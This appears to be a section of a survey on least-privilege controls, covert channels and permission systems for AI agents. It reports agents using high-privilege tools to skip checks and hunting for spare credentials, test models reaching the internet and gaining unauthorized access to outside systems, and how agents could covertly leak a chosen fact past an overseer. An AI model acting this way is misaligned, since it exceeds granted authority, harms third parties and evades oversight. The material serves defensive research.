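Parts of this argument are older than language models. Proctor and Neumann warned in 1992 that a single crucial yes-or-no answer might be enough to compromise a system. In their scenario, the person who planted the malicious program could choose the question beforehand. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already measured leaks by their value to an attacker, but they specified in advance what the attacker values. He adds that agents may themselves choose which fact to leak after reading the data, using shared knowledge that an overseer can't inspect. This makes the worst case more likely, since nobody has to know beforehand what the data contains.

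It is uncertain how much more likely this is, because Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual and he ran no experiment. He cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games, and others in which models showed some ability to hide messages. These studies make the separate steps plausible, but they do not show an agent searching a confidential file for its most damaging fact and getting it to a partner through a deliberately slowed channel.

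A leak also needs a receiver who can observe and interpret the signal. Millen notes that a malicious program has to find sensitive data and pass it to a cooperating program over a long period without setting off alarms. The cryptographer Bob Morris said "Yes" when asked at a workshop whether anyone had really tried this, but Millen reports no details. If an attacker sent the agent its instructions, the attacker is the receiver and will be watching for the answer. An agent acting on its own initiative would first need to find a receiver. The firm can make leaking harder in both cases by limiting who sees the agent's output. If the agent's drafts go only to staff, who rewrite them before sending, an outsider has much less to observe.

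Schroeder de Witt expects more capable models to make the problem worse. He argues that better monitors help a defender find channels and reduce their capacity, but better agents are also better at choosing what to send, which capacity limits don't address. He adds that if agents can verify each other's identity, an overseer can no longer test them by posing as a partner. His claim that attackers will gain more than defenders is a prediction, and a defender could also use a capable model to find the damaging facts in a file and remove them before the agent reads it.

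### Where capacity limits still work

Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits are often enough when the harm is spread over many bits. A language model's weights are a good example, since a thief needs most of them to have a working copy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the company's model weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under such a limit would take a long time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a model's answers, which an attacker could use to carry the weights out. Its checks are meant to catch the attacker or slow the theft, and it proves upper bounds on how fast weights could leave without being flagged.

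*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a sustained, fast leak would. One company can have secrets of both kinds. With leaks limited to one bit per second, an AI company's weights would take longer to leak than civilization has existed, but one of its encryption keys could leak in nine minutes.

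Proctor and Neumann thought slow channels tolerable if the data would stop being secret before it leaked, as with some military plans. They also allowed for cases where every secret has a price and stealing it slowly would cost more than the secret was worth. The date of a client's planned share sale might lose its value within weeks, but a diagnosis could remain damaging for life.

### Designs that aim for slow, visible leaks

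Recent designs for agents mostly keep the classical goal. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which an agent declares its task before starting and receives only the functions its declaration covers. A separate gateway carries out every action that affects the outside world. The researchers accept that some hidden channels will remain, because an agent can always convey information through when it acts, how much it sends and which of several acceptable outputs it chooses.

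AgenticOS would therefore release requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, limit their rate and, for sensitive work, require fixed templates. Zhao and colleagues want the remaining leaks to be slow enough to be hard to exploit, and regular enough for operators to model and monitor. They present AgenticOS as a conceptual architecture and report no measurements of how much information would still leak.

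Metere (2026) states the same aim more bluntly in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. An agent can always leak one bit by sending or withholding a message, so the defender should try to make it infeasible to extract a key or a customer record at a useful rate, and should measure the remaining leakage. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) also measures containment in bits per period across a boundary.

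These goals make sense for protecting keys and whole records, and fixed templates would help the accounting firm considerably. If its agent could only choose among eight standard replies, each reply could convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, compared with thousands in free text. However, three bits are still more than enough to reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis.

Monitoring has the same limit. If someone is leaking Ada's record at one bit per day, the firm has years to notice and stop it while most of the record is still secret. But a leak of just her diagnosis is complete before an investigator has anything unusual to look at. Schroeder de Witt similarly doubts that watching for a leak's effects will help unless they appear in time to prevent the harm.

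Proctor and Neumann wanted designers to avoid covert channels completely, even slow ones, with some exceptions. They traced many channels to hardware and software that handled both secret and less secret work, and proposed systems in which each processor worked at only one level of secrecy. Millen reports that nobody built their design. The design also wouldn't be enough for the accounting firm, because the firm's agent can leak information through the replies it is meant to write.

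The firm can, however, decide what the agent reads. Ordinary software could replace Ada's itemized medical expenses with a single total before the agent opens her file. The total would be enough for most letters about her tax. The agent then couldn't report a diagnosis from the itemized list, although an unusually large total might still let it guess that she was ill.

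## How restrictions fare in use

MiniScope, Progent and PAuth all leave some decisions to a person, who has to notice when an agent asks for too much. MiniScope's developers could only simulate that person's answers. Anthropic has records of real answers from users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

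A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but the fall during a session suggests that approval becomes a habit.

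Android used to list an app's permissions when a user installed it. *Android Permissions* (2012), a study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and that 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

Many Claude Code users turn off some or all permission requests. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which an agent can use to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

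In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team plans. This language model checks each potentially risky call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or unauthorized. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

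Anthropic, which ran the 52-case test and published both sets of figures, has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The accounting firm has a simpler option for mail because its rule is never to send any. A monitor can enforce that rule without judging anyone's intentions or asking a clerk.

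### What Microsoft 365 apps request

Users can approve only what developers request, and developers often request too much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed.

*Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined third-party apps for Microsoft 365. Most of these apps are not AI agents, but they receive permissions through the same system as agents. The researchers found 8,232 apps in Microsoft's marketplace. Even after adding apps from other sources, they could obtain both a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Some of the rest failed to install or requested no permissions, so a missing list doesn't always mean that permissions were hidden. Disclosure was uneven, though. Of three ways to install a Wikipedia app, only one showed the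 user any information about its permissions.

Longo and colleagues sorted the 1,069 apps into 24 topics by their descriptions, then looked for apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. Three detection methods agreed on 139 apps, or 13%. The researchers inspected eight of these by hand. A project management app, monday.com, requested permission to read and change how every user in an organization signs in. Vacation Tracker, an app for managing time off, requested permission to edit everyone's calendar.

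Unusual permissions aren't always excessive. Longo and colleagues conclude that six of the eight apps had permissions that were excessive or hard to justify, but their own descriptions support this for only four. Two others requested narrow permissions, limited to particular teams or chats, which stood out because few apps use them. Of the remaining two, one requested too little to do its job, and the other had broad permissions that suited its purpose.

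Comparing apps with their peers also misses excessive requests that are common among those peers. Two notification apps requested access to Teams conversations, which seemed unrelated to their purpose, but so many similar apps did the same that the method ranked these two among the least unusual. The 13% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many apps request too much. The researchers looked only at which permissions the apps requested, not which they used.

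In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its recommended settings so that an administrator must approve new apps, which users could previously approve themselves. An administrator may judge requests more carefully than a busy user, but needs information that the stores often leave out.

### Agents that choose more powerful tools than they need

A grant limits what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the granted tools. Yang and colleagues tested these choices with the 544 scenarios of ToolPrivBench, each of which an agent can complete with low-privilege tools alone. The first call to each of the three low-privilege tools failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. Yang and colleagues gave the agent five turns and counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

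Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. All eleven are older than the best models now available. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrollment tool was briefly unavailable and returned a message to retry. Instead of retrying, the agent used an administrator's tool that skipped every enrollment check.

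Agents used high-privilege tools more often after failed calls. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to a high-privilege tool in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* later compared runs with and without failures on three small models. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios. When first calls failed, it turned to a high-privilege tool too early in 56.6%. Real services fail often, so an agent that avoids high-privilege tools in a demonstration may still use them during an outage.

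Both experiments used errors that had nothing to do with permissions. Least privilege causes a different kind of error, where the platform refuses a call the agent has no right to make. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A single incident can't show how common this is, but it gives operators another reason to keep spare credentials where agents can't reach them.

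Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was an existing safety-training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. For a second model, that rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Learning to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach a model to use fewer privileges when it carries out harmless ones.

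The second remedy was an instruction to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. This helped, but less after calls had failed. The third was to train the model further on examples of good choices and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. A model scored 1 for finishing with low-privilege tools alone, 0.3 for using a high-privilege tool after trying all the others, and −1 for using one sooner, with small adjustments for length and efficiency. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

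The training and test scenarios didn't overlap, but in both, a low-privilege tool fails once and then works. The models may partly have learned that a second attempt succeeds. A test with longer outages, or with a low-privilege tool that can't do the job, would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### Showing agents the privilege of their tools

An agent can't choose the least powerful tool without information about how powerful each one is. The October 2026 experiment therefore added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10". It ran the 544 scenarios on eight models with the labels, with the least-privilege instruction, with both, and with neither. As a control, it used labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time.

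The privilege labels reduced premature use of high-privilege tools on every model that had much room to improve, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels about response time did not reduce it on any of them, so the improvement came from the content of the privilege labels and not just from the extra text.

However, most of this improvement only delayed the switch to high-privilege tools. In a typical case, Qwen3.5-397B was asked to publish an article. Without help, it tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once each, then switched to the same high-privilege tool. By Yang and colleagues' measure, this counts as a success, although a second call to any of the ordinary tools would have worked. With both labels and instruction, the agent retried the first tool, which succeeded.

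The share of tasks that agents completed without any high-privilege tool gives a better picture. These are the results for the five larger models.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
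| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The instruction helped more than the labels did, probably because it told the agent to retry. Adding labels to the instruction helped three of these models further but not the other two. An operator can try both with little effort, but even in the best result in the table, almost a third of tasks were either unfinished or finished with a tool the agent didn't need.

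The labels in the main experiment also separated the two kinds of tool perfectly, but an operator's own labels might not. Two small models kept most of the benefit when 30% of the costs were random. An agent can follow a wrong label as easily as a right one, so an attacker who could edit the labels could steer it toward a dangerous tool. The labels need to come from a source that the agent's inputs can't change.

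### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes metering an agent's permissions in a way that the agent can see and a separate system enforces. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, which are not metered. It can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. While the agent holds them, they use up a budget that refills gradually. The system removes them when their time runs out, when the agent returns them, or when the budget is empty.

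The agent pays at the rate

ρ = s · Σ h(g) · w(g), taken over all borrowed permissions g.

Here w(g) is the permission's power, for which the paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h(g) starts at 1 and rises when an agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination of properties. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. The value of s is 1.5 when the session has one of these three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

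In the paper's example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public project. Its session already includes untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the project would add an outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes, it would use 240 units. It would use 93 if it read first, borrowed write access only when it was ready and returned both promptly.

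A session keeps its properties even after the agent returns a permission, because the agent may remember what it read. The accounting firm's agent reads strangers' messages and clients' private data, so it couldn't get permission to send mail for the rest of the session. That would suit the firm's rule, but an agent that was supposed to answer clients couldn't do so unless the owner approved an exception or passed cleaned-up data to a new session.

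The budget limits how much borrowed power an agent can hold and for how long. If e(t) is the total power of its borrowed permissions at time t, b is the budget at the start and r is the refill rate, then over a period of length T

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + rT + any extra budget the owner approves.

The limit holds even if an attacker controls the agent, provided that the agent has no other source of credentials. The agent can exceed it slightly if the system takes time to withdraw permissions. But the limit restricts exposure rather than harm, since an agent can read and disclose a secret within seconds. An attacker could also block legitimate work by making the agent waste its budget.

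The proposal includes a small simulation with illustrative numbers but no experiment on real agents, so it is still unknown whether agents would respond to the costs. The closest evidence so far comes from the tests with labels, which suggest that showing an agent the cost of a permission won't be enough on its own. However, those tests had no budget, so enforcing one might change the result.

### Test environments that stayed connected to the internet

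Isolation doesn't depend on an agent's choices, but in 2026 two AI companies found that agents had left environments meant to contain them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

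The earliest incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until July, when it began a review after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Infosecurity Magazine reported in September that Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which its first review had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation.

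A connection left open by mistake could stay open for months because it doesn't stop anyone from working. Saltzer and Schroeder warned of this danger in errors that allow too much access. An operator therefore has to test that forbidden connections are blocked.

The false statement in the instructions may also have made things worse. The models took real systems for part of the exercise, and Anthropic thinks that accurate instructions might have changed what they did. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognized real systems and carried on. Anthropic's lessons are mostly about checking. Before a test begins, someone should verify every possible route to the internet, and during the test someone should watch the logs. Anthropic also wants outside suppliers to meet the same security standards as its own systems. (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment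 and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given a model internet access.)

OpenAI had isolated its models, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the isolation on their way into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for programs that run model-written code. It designed its new network controls so that an attacker who takes over one program or supporting service can't reach the internet. It also removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a program holds even when it isn't using them.

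To make these changes, OpenAI paused some work immediately and then, for two weeks, stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, a significant number of its research workloads had still not moved to the new environments. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI published no measurements of how well the new controls work, so outsiders cannot compare the delays and added computing with the results.

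### The cost of refusals

A restriction can look safe simply because it blocks everything. To detect this, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) defines an "over-block rate", the share of tasks needing authorization that fail because the agent never saw a tool it needed and could properly have been authorized to use. A low rate of attacks means more when a study also reports a figure like this.

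In Anthropic's tests of its classifier, blocking fewer harmless calls meant missing more cases where the agent had overreached. The classifier first screens calls quickly and cautiously, then rechecks those it flagged. The first step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the cases of overreach. With both steps, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls but missed 17% of those cases. At that rate, a session of 200 harmless calls would include about one mistaken refusal. A mistaken refusal usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

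It is harder to say how much restrictions slow people down. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the classifier completed about 25% more code changes than others. But those customers chose to adopt it, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

Most experiments on agents record only whether each task was completed, so the results don't show the consequences of a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the ToolPrivBench tasks without help, mainly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the problem. If the accounting firm's agent couldn't save a draft, a benchmark would count one failed task whether or not the agent reported the problem. If the agent reported it, a clerk could write the reply in a few minutes. If the agent didn't and a client missed a tax deadline,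 the client might have to pay a penalty.

These experiments also end before an operator can react to the restrictions. Microsoft describes teams that add permissions and rarely remove them, and Claude Code users write broad rules. Both suggest that people loosen restrictions that keep interrupting them. If so, a strict grant could leave an agent with more authority after six months than a moderate one would. Testing this would require following real operators for months and recording each permission they added and why.

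US government officials disagree about how much of this burden people should carry. At an October 2026 event covered by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection argued that a person must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets could keep someone involved at every step. Rojas preferred to monitor agents continuously and give them minimal privileges, separate from those of the employees who use them.
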